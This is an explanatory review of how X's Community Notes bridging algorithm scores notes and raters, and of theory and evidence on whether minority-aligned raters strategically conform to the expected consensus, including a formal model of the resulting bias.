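# Strategic conformity and minority viewpoints in consensus-seeking rating systems: theory, measurement and effects on polarisation

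## How consensus rating systems choose what to show and whom to trust

A consensus-seeking rating system lets a platform's users decide which posts or corrections everyone else sees, and gives extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. The largest and best documented example is Community Notes, on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Twitter opened it to a first group of American users on 25 January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and renamed it in November 2022. Enrolled users, called contributors, write short notes that correct a post or add context to it, and rate each other's notes. An algorithm uses those ratings to select the notes shown to the public. According to X's Community Notes team, Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar schemes (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*).

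The system depends on contributors rating notes honestly. But X also scores contributors, largely by comparing their ratings with the outcome the algorithm eventually reaches. Contributors whose views few other raters share may therefore have a reason to rate a note the way they expect the consensus to go, regardless of their own opinion. If many did this, the ratings would show less disagreement than there is among the raters. The strength of this incentive depends on the details of the rules, so this section describes them first.

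### Notes, ratings and statuses

A note is a short text, often with a link to a source, attached to one post. Contributors who see it can rate it Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful (Twitter added the middle option after launch) and can tick reasons for their choice. The algorithm uses these ratings to give the note a status. Notes with the status *Currently Rated Helpful* appear under the post for every user of X, while those with the status *Currently Rated Not Helpful* are rejected. All other notes have the status *Needs More Ratings*. This name is slightly misleading, since a note on which raters flatly disagree can keep collecting ratings without ever changing status.

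Most notes remain without a verdict. In June 2026, Miller and colleagues looked at notes by human writers that had either reached a verdict or collected at least ten ratings. Of these, 10.4% were Helpful, 9.0% were Not Helpful, and roughly four in five had no verdict. This affects raters too, because X judges them only on notes that reach a verdict.

### From counting votes to bridging

At first Birdwatch simply counted ratings, and the results were poor. A note was classed as helpful if it had at least three ratings and a helpfulness score of at least 0.5. The journalism institute Poynter (2021) described a note defending a post in which the YouTuber Tim Pool claimed that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged. The note relied on a misreading of a Time magazine article, but it scored 0.68 and was classed as helpful. On 17 February 2021 Twitter raised the minimums to five ratings and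 a score of 0.84. Only 126 of nearly 2,700 notes met them, and the note defending Pool did not.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, reconstruct the majority rule as assigning Helpful when at least 84% of ratings are positive and Not Helpful when 29% or fewer are. "Supermajority" would be a more accurate name, because the threshold for Helpful is well above half.

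A high threshold for showing notes helps little if the raters are unrepresentative. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), researchers at Twitter, observed in *Birdwatch* that contributors mostly rate notes they come across while using Twitter normally, so people who follow a post's author are much more likely to rate the notes on it. The raters of any one note are therefore a skewed sample, and outside researchers had pointed out that an organised group could skew it further.

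Twitter responded with the bridging rule, under which a note needs Helpful ratings from people who usually disagree. Bertani and colleagues date the switch to 28 February 2022 and its public announcement to 3 March. A banner on the rating screen told contributors that majority rule no longer decided a note's status. Twitter explained in *Building a better Birdwatch* that it infers differences in perspective from people's past ratings and does not use demographics.

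On 3 March, Twitter also began showing notes to a small random group of ordinary American users. Until then, only the roughly 10,000 people in the pilot could see them (Poynter, 2022). Because the scoring rule and the audience changed within days of each other, it is hard to tell whether the new rule made raters less polarised.

### The rating model

The bridging rule rests on a statistical model that Wojcik and colleagues published in October 2022. Ratings enter it as numbers, with 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. For any rater and any note, the model makes a prediction:

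> predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The global mean is the general readiness of all raters to call notes helpful.
- The rater intercept is one person's leniency. Some people like nearly every note they see.
- The rater factor places the rater on a single axis of disagreement, and the note factor places the note on the same axis. If both have the same sign, their product is positive and the prediction goes up. If the signs differ, it goes down.
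- The note intercept is the support left over, which neither the leniency of the raters nor their place on the axis can explain.

The last of these is the note's score. A note with an intercept of at least 0.40 gets Helpful status.

The model learns the axis entirely from who has agreed with whom, without any information about what the axis represents. Its direction is arbitrary, because reversing every plus and minus sign leaves the predictions unchanged. In American data the axis is plausibly closely related to party, but Bertani and colleagues warn against reading it as a direct measure of political ideology. A "minority-aligned" rater is therefore only someone on the side of the axis with fewer raters, and may well belong to a majority in the country as a whole.

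Consider an example in which the global mean is 0.2 and raters have intercepts of zero and sit at either +0.6 or −0.6 on the axis. They rate two notes, a partisan one and a broadly liked one.

| Note | Note intercept | Note factor | Prediction for rater at +0.6 | Prediction for rater at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
| Broadly liked | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

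For the partisan note and the first rater, the sum is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.78. For the second rater, the last term is negative and the total is −0.18. (Real ratings cannot be below zero, but the model is a straight-line approximation, so its predictions can be.) The rater at +0.6 likes the two notes about equally, so only the other rater's reaction distinguishes them.

Suppose ten people rate each note, nine of them at +0.6, and each person marks a note Helpful when the prediction is above one half. The partisan note gets 90% positive ratings, so it passes the old 84% rule, but it fails the bridging rule because its intercept is 0.1. The broadly liked note passes both rules.

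The algorithm estimates all the intercepts and factors together from the ratings, using regularised least squares. "Least squares" means choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, and "regularised" means adding a penalty for large values to that sum. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty at 0.15 times the square of each intercept (including the global mean) and 0.03 times the square of each factor. Starting from rough values, the algorithm adjusts them in small steps until the sum of squared gaps and penalties stops falling.

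Much of the reason a note needs support from both sides to earn a high intercept is that the penalty is 0.15 on intercepts and only 0.03 on factors. Because intercepts are penalised five times as heavily, the algorithm explains a note's popularity by the side its raters are on where it can, and by the intercept otherwise. If only people at +0.6 have rated a note, all of them Helpful, fitting their ratings means raising the prediction from 0.2 towards 1, a rise of at most 0.8. If the raters' own numbers and the global mean stay fixed, the penalty is smallest when about 64% of the rise comes from the note factor and 36% from the note intercept. The intercept then cannot exceed about 0.29, however many more people at +0.6 rate the note Helpful. Once people at −0.6 also rate it Helpful, the rise has to come from the intercept, because any change in the factor that raises the prediction for one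 group lowers it for the other.

The same arithmetic implies that raters near the centre can raise a note's score more than raters far out on one side. For raters at +0.3, the ceiling is about 0.55, which is above the threshold.

A single axis represents human disagreement crudely, but when Wojcik and colleagues added a second, the prediction error on held-out ratings only fell from 0.076 to 0.073. They also had little data, with a median of four ratings per note and eight per rater. To get stable estimates, they dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.

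The 0.40 threshold appears throughout the literature. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes the basic test as requiring both an intercept above 0.4 and a note factor below 0.5 in absolute value. The partisan note in the table would fail both conditions.

The threshold for Not Helpful is less settled. Wojcik and colleagues put it at −0.08, while *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives −0.05. On 28 February 2025, X added a separate route to rejection (Community Notes, *Update ranking-notes.md*, 2025). Under this rule, a note becomes Not Helpful if at least three raters on each side of the axis have rated it, the average rating on each side is 0.4 or lower, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or lower. Counts of Not Helpful notes from different years or code versions are therefore not strictly comparable. Changes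 to the rules also affect raters, because a Not Helpful verdict is one of the two outcomes X checks them against.

### Judging the raters

Everything so far concerns aggregation, which means turning many ratings into one verdict. Alimohammadi and colleagues distinguish it from auditing, which means deciding whose ratings to trust. A platform could audit its raters in many ways, such as testing them on questions with known answers. X mostly checks whether its raters agreed with the verdict, which Alimohammadi and colleagues call consensus-based auditing.

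X's older audit is part of the scoring algorithm, which runs the model twice. The first run includes everyone with enough ratings and produces provisional verdicts. The algorithm then gives each contributor a rater helpfulness score, which in the original version was the share of their eligible ratings that matched those verdicts. It excludes anyone who scores below 66%, and the second run decides the final verdict on each note without them. Contributors who write notes must also have at least five Helpful notes for every Not Helpful one and an average note intercept of at least 0.05.

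These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings in the data of Wojcik and colleagues. Bertani and colleagues count 12,813 people who rated notes between March and September 2022, of whom 2,171 remained after all the filters, including the minimum number of ratings.

A later version of the formula appears in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*:

> rater helpfulness score = (matching ratings − 10 × abusive notes rated Helpful) ÷ eligible ratings

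A note counts as abusive if a separate run of the model flags it as an extreme case of harassment or abuse. A rater with 20 eligible ratings, 15 of them matching, scores 0.75 and stays in because the cut-off is 0.66. One Helpful rating on an abusive note would lower that score to 0.25, and the rater would be excluded.

X counts a rating towards a contributor's own score only if they made it within 48 hours of the note's creation (after which X publishes the rating data) and before the note had a verdict. For notes written before 18 May 2022, only the first five ratings on each note counted. Ineligible ratings still affect the note's status.

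The rule achieves X's stated aim of stopping people from looking up settled notes and copying the answer, but contributors can still guess. An experienced contributor can often predict a note's final status from its tone, subject and sources, and a correct guess earns as much credit as an honest judgement that matches the outcome. Notes that stay at Needs More Ratings drop out of the calculation, so a contributor loses nothing by expressing an unpopular view on a note too divided to reach a verdict. The pressure to conform therefore falls on notes where the contributor expects a verdict and expects to disagree with it.

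The second audit controls who may write notes. Twitter announced it on 7 September 2022 (original post quoted in Digital Trends, 2022). Under the new rules on Twitter's blog, newcomers start with a Rating Impact of zero and cannot write notes until they reach five. The score rises when a contributor rates a note before it has a status and the rating matches the status it later gets. It falls when the rating turns out to be the opposite, according to the Community Notes guide, as quoted in Social Media Today. Contributors do not lose points for leaving a difficult note unrated.

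Writing Impact is the corresponding score for authors, and it depends on the verdicts their notes receive. According to Alimohammadi and colleagues, authors lose the right to write when at least three of their five most recent notes have ended as Not Helpful. MediaPost's *Birdwatch, Twitter's Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Feature, Now Available To All U.S. Users* explained in October 2022 that they must earn five more points of Rating Impact to regain it. They earn these points when their ratings of other people's notes agree with the verdicts on those notes.

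At first the five-point requirement applied only to people who joined from September on. On 21 December 2022, more than three months later, X extended it to everyone, saying that it had improved the average quality of notes. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* (2022) reproduces X's post, which allowed contributors who joined before September to keep the right to write notes if they instead had a Writing Impact of at least one.

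In its September 2022 announcement, Twitter made only writing depend on agreement with the consensus, and under the guide from that period everyone who joined could rate. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the change as applying to both rating and writing. A separate helpfulness filter can cancel a person's ratings, and it seems to be older, because the special treatment of notes from before 18 May 2022 makes little sense unless X was already scoring raters by then. Contributors therefore had some reason to match the consensus before September 2022. The change added a visible score tied to permission to write, so any test of whether raters conformed afterwards tests the effect of that addition.

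### The rules in 2026, and Meta's version

| Rule | Start | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Show a note at 84% positive ratings | 17 February 2021 | Replaced on 28 February 2022 |
| Show a note that raters who usually disagree both find helpful | 28 February 2022 | In force in June (Miller and colleagues) |
| Leave out raters with a helpfulness score under 0.66 | Apparently by May 2022 | X still documented the filter in May (Bertani and colleagues); the exact figure is harder to date |
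| Earn a Rating Impact of 5 before writing | 7 September 2022 for newcomers, 21 December 2022 for all | Bertani and colleagues describe the requirement as current, citing X's guide as of 1 November |
| Lock authors after three Not Helpful notes in their last five | September 2022, when Twitter announced locks | Current in the account of Alimohammadi and colleagues |

The core of the model has changed little. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran X's official code on the whole history of ratings up to 5 May 2026, and the code still used the same kind of calculation to produce the note intercept. X has added a good deal around this core. By March 2025 it was running several copies of the model on different parts of the data: one for countries where the programme is well established, one for countries where it is new, and others for particular topics. The topic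 models skip the filter on raters because they have less data and the filter would remove too many ratings. A contributor who fails the filter can therefore still influence the outcome for some notes.

To let more ratings arrive, X also waits at least 30 minutes before showing any note that qualifies as Helpful, and up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note will lose that status. The rating model still determines the note's final status, according to Community Notes documentation from that month. By mid-2026 a note needed about ten ratings in practice to become Helpful, twice the old minimum. AI programs have also been able to propose notes since September 2025, but contributors' ratings still determine which ones X shows.

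In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and introduce its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta began with X's open-source algorithm. In a request for advice to its Oversight Board, it described a "Helpful Consensus" score that combines helpfulness and consensus. Helpfulness is the number of Helpful ratings from contributors with enough rating history. Consensus is whether those ratings come from people who have disagreed before. In Meta's example, two contributors like the same five notes about football videos and a third dislikes all five. The first two cannot get a note published by themselves, but a sixth note is more likely to be published if all three like it. Meta publishes a note when the combined score passes a threshold, which it does not specify.

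The company also said that a rule that depends on past disagreement may produce fewer notes in countries where people disagree less, or along ethnic lines more than political ones. This problem tends to be hard to see in X's American data.

As of 9 September 2026, Meta had fully launched the feature only in the United States and was testing it in 16 Latin American countries, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. Raters choose between Helpful and Not Helpful, with no middle option, and cannot change a rating afterwards. Their ratings start to count once they have submitted ten, and a published note's status locks after two weeks. Contributors may write notes as soon as Meta admits them, without first earning points for agreeing with others. Meta's raters would therefore be a natural comparison group for X's, but X releases its code and ratings publicly, while Meta was still working out how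 to share information about how different viewpoints shape its notes.

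## What strategic conformity is and how it differs from persuasion, herding and silence

Strategic conformity means rating a note closer to the anticipated consensus than one's own judgement warrants, in order to gain standing or avoid a penalty. The anticipated consensus is the outcome that a rater expects the system to reach. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The rater has a private judgement of the note.
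2. The rater has a forecast of the verdict.
3. The platform rewards raters for matching the verdict, or penalises them for missing it.

The reward also has to be the reason for the vote. If X abolished its contributor scores and changed nothing else, a contributor who had been conforming strategically would go back to voting on their own opinion, while one who had come to agree with the majority would keep voting the same way.

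A rater who conforms strategically can depart only partly from their own opinion. Someone who thinks a note is worthless but expects it to pass might choose Somewhat Helpful rather than Helpful.

### Five raters and one note

Suppose five contributors come across a note that most raters like. Each of them is sceptical of it at first.

| What happens | Vote | If X stopped rewarding agreement | Name for it |
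|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor follows the note's sources and changes their mind | Helpful | Same vote | Persuasion |
| The contributor sees that others voted Helpful and assumes they know more | Helpful | Same vote | Herding |
| The contributor expects the note to pass and does not want to lose points over it | None | Probably Not Helpful | Silence |
| The contributor is tired of losing points and stops rating altogether | None | Might have stayed | Exit |
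| The contributor still thinks the note is wrong, but wants permission to write notes | Helpful | Not Helpful | Strategic conformity |

Contributors who skip a note, leave the programme or vote against their own judgement are all reacting to the scores, but only those who vote against their own judgement add false opinions to the data.

Under the bridging rule, conformity would lead X to show more of the notes that the majority likes, while silence would lead it to show fewer. If a minority-aligned rater insincerely votes Helpful on such a note, the algorithm treats the vote as a sign that the note appeals across the divide and raises the note intercept. If the same rater skips the note, that sign is missing and the note is more likely to stay at Needs More Ratings.

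Exit can make raters look more united even though nobody has changed a vote, because those who disagreed have left. Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs of changed votes and also of withdrawal. After the 2022 rule, minority-aligned raters gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, relative to other raters.

X's public data show how contributors voted but not why, and three of the five contributors above leave the same Helpful rating. Researchers therefore have to infer conformity from patterns across many votes, and persuasion, herding and silence each predict some of those patterns too.

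### Copying people who may know more

Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992) gives the classic account of herding. In its example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Common knowledge slightly favours A, but 99 of the 100 have a private tip that B is better. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first, and goes to A. The second person can work out that the first had a tip for A. That tip and their own tip for B cancel out, so they follow the common knowledge and go to A too. The third person learns nothing from the second's choice, so they face the same decision and also choose A. Everyone else does the same, although nearly all the tips favoured B. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described a similar process in the same year and called it an informational cascade.

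The diners in this story choose sincerely, since each wants a good meal and picks the restaurant favoured by the evidence they have. They get no reward for eating where the others eat, so the third condition is not met.

Online ratings show herding, and the best-known evidence is an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*. Over five months, they randomly gave comments on a news site similar to Reddit an initial artificial up-vote or down-vote, or left them untouched. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The next person to see an artificially up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it than an untouched one, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Down-votes had no such lasting effect because some users added more down-votes while others corrected the score, and the two reactions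 cancelled out. The herding appeared on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

A higher score could mean that people changed how they voted, or only that the fake vote attracted more favourable voters. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained that the researchers could separate the two because they observed the same users repeatedly. The fake votes led more people to vote, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter. The proportion of up-votes rose within groups of users, so at least part of the effect came from changed voting. Votes alone cannot show whether those users privately thought better of the comments.

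Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, deliberately paid participants for accuracy and not for agreement. They put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. Each answer earned 1.40 Swiss francs if it was within 10% of the truth, with smaller sums for answers within 20% and 40%.

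When students saw each other's answers, the spread of estimates still shrank considerably, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this by counting how many estimates lay on each side of the true value, up to a maximum of six, and the count was about one lower than in groups that did not see each other's answers. The students nevertheless became more confident. Their increased confidence makes conformity harder to distinguish from persuasion, since people who have moved towards a group may end up believing its answer.

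Other researchers have disputed the result on accuracy. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) described it as surprising, because earlier work had found that feedback improved estimates. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* later reviewed the evidence and also found studies on both sides. The disagreement may partly result from what participants were shown. Lorenz and colleagues showed students the ordinary average. On the murder question, the ordinary average of the first estimates was 838, far above the true figure of 198, because a few students guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean, which gives less weight to such guesses, was 174.

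For Community Notes, the convergence matters more than the accuracy. People's answers still converged when they were paid only for being right, so a fall in disagreement among raters is weak evidence of strategic conformity unless the raters could not see each other's votes.

The kind of reward affects how much people copy others. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019), 141 people in 23 groups marked locations on a map of London. In some rounds they saw their group's average position before answering again. When each person could win a prize for their own accuracy, they moved towards that average and the group became less accurate. When the prize depended on the accuracy of the group's average, their answers stayed about as varied as when they saw nothing. This counts against the intuition that individual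 rewards encourage independent thinking. Copying the average is sensible for someone who wants to be right, but it reduces the variety that makes the average useful.

### Social pressure, false opinions and silence

People also go along with a group because they care what its members think of them. *A normative theory of luck* calls this the normative side of social influence, as opposed to the informational side, where people assume that others know more.

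The economist Douglas Bernheim modelled normative conformity in *A Theory of Conformity* (1994). In the model, people have different tastes but also want esteem, and others infer their tastes from their actions. If esteem matters enough, people with moderate tastes all choose the same action, although their private choices would differ. People with extreme tastes refuse, because conforming would take them too far from what they prefer. Similarly, raters near the centre of the axis give up less by voting with the majority than those far out on one side.

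The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argued that it can keep an unpopular regime in place, because each opponent sees mostly people who appear to support the regime. That support can collapse quickly once a few people speak honestly, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

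Strategic conformity is closest to preference falsification. In both, people express opinions that differ from the ones they privately hold, which leads observers to overestimate agreement. In Kuran's account of preference falsification, citizens fear other people's reactions, whereas a Community Notes contributor can lose points even if nobody else knows how they voted.

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, a German political scientist, proposed the spiral of silence in 1974, a theory in which people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their opinion then looks rarer than it is, which makes others who share it more reluctant to speak. Noelle-Neumann allowed for a "hard core" who speak up regardless. Those who keep quiet say nothing false, so their behaviour corresponds to skipping a note.

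Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, looked for this on Reddit. They could not tell from posts what people had decided not to post, so they surveyed active members of political communities. Their main analysis used 439 responses from 58 people in 12 communities. Participants picked the side they agreed with on subjects such as abortion rights or military spending, said whether most of the community agreed, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post their view. The researchers left out opinions that participants thought the community should not allow.

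Participants said they were likely to post their view in 27.9% of cases when they believed they were in the minority, and in about half of cases when they believed the majority agreed with them. (The paper gives the second figure as both 47.2% and 52.8%, which add up to 100%, so one may be the share who would not post.) The researchers count the other 72.1% of minority responses as silence, but these include people who chose the neutral midpoint of the scale. The answers also concern an imagined situation, and people may behave differently in a real one.

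The gap was smaller for voting. Participants were likely to up-vote someone else's comment in 65.4% of cases when they thought its view was in the minority, and in 83.0% when they thought it was in the majority. After adjusting for differences between participants and communities, Zhao and colleagues estimated that being in the minority lowered willingness to post by 0.76 points on the seven-point scale. The estimated drop for up-voting was 0.22 points, which was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers had expected a weaker effect on up-voting because up-votes on Reddit are anonymous.

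Rating a note is more like up-voting than posting, and contributors to Community Notes appear to each other under aliases, so social pressure alone is probably modest. But the scoring algorithm links every eligible rating to the contributor's account despite the alias.

The survey also found that people who felt outnumbered were less willing to speak in communities where moderators removed more posts. The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought moderation would protect unpopular speakers from attack. They suggest that members may have feared that their own comments would be removed, although the survey cannot establish the cause.

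### What paying for agreement does

Some online systems have openly rewarded agreement. In the ESP game, an early scheme for labelling images, two players saw the same picture and scored when both typed the same word. Neither could see what the other was typing. The game collected labels for over 100 million images without anyone checking the answers.

The drawback is that players have a reason to leave out anything their partner may not know. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, give the example of someone who recognises a woodcock but types "bird". They proved that such games have a stable outcome in which players report only their common knowledge, meaning what both know, what both know that both know, and so on, so an expert's extra knowledge is lost. The loss is harmless in this example because "bird" is still correct.

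It can be worse. Waggoner and Chen describe a game with two possible answers, which can be called A and B, and three possible situations:

| Situation | Probability | True answer | What player 1 knows | What player 2 knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | A | It is the first | It is the first or second |
| Second | 0.35 | B | It is the second or third | It is the first or second |
| Third | 0.25 | B | It is the second or third | It is the third |

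Each player earns a point if both give the same answer. Suppose player 2 honestly reports the more likely answer. Player 2 cannot tell the first two situations apart, and A is slightly more likely (0.40 against 0.35), so player 2 reports A. In the third situation, player 2 reports B.

In the second and third situations, player 1 knows that the answer is B but cannot tell which of the two situations it is. The probability that it is the second is 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or about 58%, and in that situation player 2 will report A, so player 1 does better by reporting A as well. Player 1 therefore reports A in every situation, and once player 2 works this out, player 2 does the same. Neither player ever reports B, even though it is the true answer 60% of the time and both players know it is the answer in the third situation.

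Whether this unravelling happens depends on the question. Waggoner and Chen showed that when the game asks for an average, and the reward falls with the squared distance between the two reports, the same reasoning settles on the average that common knowledge implies. It can unravel when the game asks for the most likely answer. A Community Notes verdict is a category, so it is closer to the second type of question, though a contributor there is guessing what a large crowd and an algorithm will do.

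Kamar and Horvitz warned that workers can game rewards for agreeing with a peer or with a system's final answer. In *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2012), they proposed paying each worker for how well their report helps predict the answer the others would reach without them. This assumes each task has a correct answer, but there may be no correct answer to whether a note is helpful.

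### A contributor who expects to be outvoted

A contributor might find a note unhelpful but expect 70% of other raters to call it Helpful. If the system awarded a point whenever a vote matched that of one randomly chosen rater, voting Helpful would earn 0.7 points on average and voting Not Helpful 0.3, so the contributor would earn 0.4 points less by voting honestly.

X compares votes with the verdict, so an honest vote carries no penalty when a note gets no verdict. Under the old majority rule, a note with exactly 70% positive ratings got no verdict. Under the bridging rule, such a note will probably get no verdict either if the positive ratings all come from one side of the axis, but it may well pass if they come from both sides.

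Suppose the contributor expects support from both sides and estimates a 50% chance of a Helpful verdict, a 10% chance of a Not Helpful verdict and a 40% chance of no verdict. Suppose also that a match earns one point and a miss loses one point.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| Vote Helpful | 0.5 − 0.1 | +0.4 |
| Do not rate | No points at stake | 0 |
| Vote Not Helpful | 0.1 − 0.5 | −0.4 |

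In terms of points, the insincere vote is the best option and the honest vote is worse than not voting. The contributor's choice depends on how much they want the points and how much they mind misreporting their opinion. Someone who minds a little will vote Helpful. Someone who minds more will skip the note, and only someone who particularly wants to register an objection will vote Not Helpful. The same rule can therefore produce conformity, silence and honest dissent among people who hold the same view of the note.

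Most contributors rarely have to choose between rating honestly and agreeing with the majority, because if they hold typical views, their own reaction to a note is a good guide to how others will react. This is the argument for X's approach, which rewards typical raters for reading carefully and catches people who vote at random or in bad faith. Minority-aligned raters, however, may know from experience that their reactions are a poor guide to the verdict.

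### Hiding the verdict until after the vote

X already removes the reward for copying a known result by not crediting late ratings. The experiment by Muchnik and colleagues suggests that such copying would otherwise be common. Hiding other people's votes as well would make ordinary herding difficult.

Neither measure stops contributors from forecasting the outcome. The players in Waggoner and Chen's game answer at the same moment and never see each other's reports, yet they converge on the wrong answer. Alimohammadi and colleagues describe contributors who vote before the outcome exists and predict it from past notes, earlier verdicts and the published scoring rule.

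In the Zurich experiment, anticipation alone may have narrowed opinions. The students' first estimates, made before they had anyone else's to copy, seemed less varied in the rounds where the group would later see them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have expected to feel uneasy about standing out. The evidence is thin because the difference came mainly from the questions about crime.

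Secrecy can still weaken the incentive by making verdicts harder to predict. If the contributor in the last example put the chances at 35% for Helpful and 25% for Not Helpful, an insincere vote would gain 0.1 points instead of 0.4. If the chances were equal, it would gain nothing. Secrecy therefore helps less when contributors can still predict the verdicts.

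## A mathematical model of raters who are penalised for disagreeing

Alimohammadi and colleagues build a general model of the choice facing a contributor who expects to be outvoted. They use it to work out how notes' scores, and the apparent size of each side, change when many raters adjust their votes to the outcome they expect. For the sake of argument, they assume that raters' private opinions have the form X's rating model assumes, and ask whether the algorithm would still correctly estimate how helpful a note is once raters began to guess the outcome.

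### The best compromise between honesty and agreement

Each rater in the model has a private signal, r, which is the rating they would give if nothing were at stake. It equals the prediction of X's rating model plus some random noise. The rater also has a forecast, m, of the anticipated consensus. They choose the report, a, that makes the following loss as small as possible:

> loss = ρ/2 × (a − r)² + (1 − ρ)/2 × (a − m)²

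The first half is the cost of misreporting one's opinion, and the second half is the expected penalty for missing the consensus. The weight ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the rater is fully honest, and at 0 they report only their forecast. Because the gaps are squared, a small departure costs very little and a large one costs a lot, so the rater does best by giving up a little on both sides. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which means ρ(a − r) + (1 − ρ)(a − m) = 0, or

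> a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m

Suppose a rater with ρ = 0.7 privately rates a note 0.2 and expects the consensus to be 0.8. The best report is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Its loss is about 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the honest report of 0.2 and 0.126 for full agreement at 0.8.

Alimohammadi and colleagues let ρ differ between notes but not between raters, and assume that it is lower for more controversial notes. If ρ were 0.95 on a less controversial note, the same rater would report 0.23.

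### What happens to a note's score

If every rater is honest, ρ is 1 throughout. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that the estimated note intercept then converges to the true one as the numbers of raters and notes grow. The proof requires the platform to know the average rater factor, c. In the theory, the majority is on the positive side of the axis, so c is above zero.

This requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because ratings alone cannot fix the zero point of the axis. Adding 0.1 to every rater factor and subtracting 0.1 times the note factor from every note intercept leaves all the predictions unchanged. In the proof, the fit places the average rater at zero, and the estimated intercept converges on the true intercept plus c times the note factor. If c is 0.5, a note with a factor of 0.4 would gain 0.2, and a note on the minority side with a factor of −0.4 would lose 0.2. A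 platform that knows c can subtract c times the note factor. X has no separate measurement of c, and its algorithm sets the zero point through the penalties on large values.

Once ρ is below 1 for some notes, the estimated intercept is wrong for at least one note, even with unlimited data and a known c. The error depends on the gap, δ, between the forecast and the note's baseline, which is the global mean plus the true note intercept. On average, conformity moves the reports on a note by (1 − ρ)δ. The algorithm cannot distinguish this movement from real support, except that it absorbs the average movement across all notes into the global mean. For a note with a factor of zero,

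> estimated intercept = true intercept + (1 − ρ)δ − average movement across notes

Suppose the global mean is 0.2, a note's true intercept is 0.35, ρ is 0.7 and the average movement is 0.02. If raters expect a consensus of 0.85, δ is 0.30 and their reports rise by 0.09. After subtracting the average movement, the estimated intercept is 0.42, so the note passes the 0.40 threshold even though its true intercept is below it. If raters expect 0.10 instead, the estimate drops to about 0.20. In both cases, the raters' forecast is partly self-fulfilling.

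The theorem establishes an error for at least one note, but not how many notes would change status or which side would gain.

### Why the minority looks smaller

The model also has a consequence for where the algorithm places raters. If f is a rater's true factor, the expected estimate is

> estimated rater factor = wf + c(1 − w)

where w is an average of ρ across notes. Each note counts in proportion to the square of its factor, so divisive notes dominate. Suppose there are two notes, one with a factor of 0.5 on which raters are honest (ρ = 1), and one with a factor of 1 on which ρ is 0.75. Then w = (0.25 × 1 + 1 × 0.75) ÷ 1.25 = 0.8, although the plain average of ρ is 0.875.

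With w at 0.8 and c at 0.5, every estimate is 0.8 times the true factor plus 0.1:

| True rater factor | Expected estimate | Apparent side |
|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | −0.38 | Minority |
| −0.20 | −0.06 | Minority |
| −0.10 | +0.02 | Majority |
| +0.50 | +0.50 | Majority |
| +0.90 | +0.82 | Majority |

All raters move towards the average of 0.5, including those far out on the majority side, but only minority-aligned raters near the centre change sides. The estimate is zero when f = −c(1 − w)/w, which here is −0.5 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = −0.125. The algorithm therefore puts raters with f between −0.125 and 0 on the majority side.

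Suppose rater factors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. A quarter of the raters are truly below zero, but only 18.75% are below −0.125, so the minority appears to have lost a quarter of its members although nobody has changed their mind or left.

The size of the minority's loss depends on how many raters lie between the cut-off and zero. Alimohammadi and colleagues state that the minority's share falls whenever w is between 0 and 1, but it would stay the same in a population of two distant camps with nobody between −0.125 and 0. The formula also moves and compresses the whole distribution without changing its shape, which matters for tests of whether opinions form two camps.

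### Does the algorithm have to shrink the minority?

The formula treats the true note factors as known, whereas X has to estimate them as well. Suppose ρ is 0.8 on every note. The part of the ratings that depends on both the rater and the note then falls from f × g to 0.8 × f × g, where g is the note factor. The algorithm can match this by moving raters closer together, or by leaving them where they were and treating every note as 20% less divisive. Alimohammadi and colleagues also derive a shrinkage of note factors, treating the true rater factors as known. The rater and note factors cannot both shrink in full, because the product would then fall to 0.64 × f × g.

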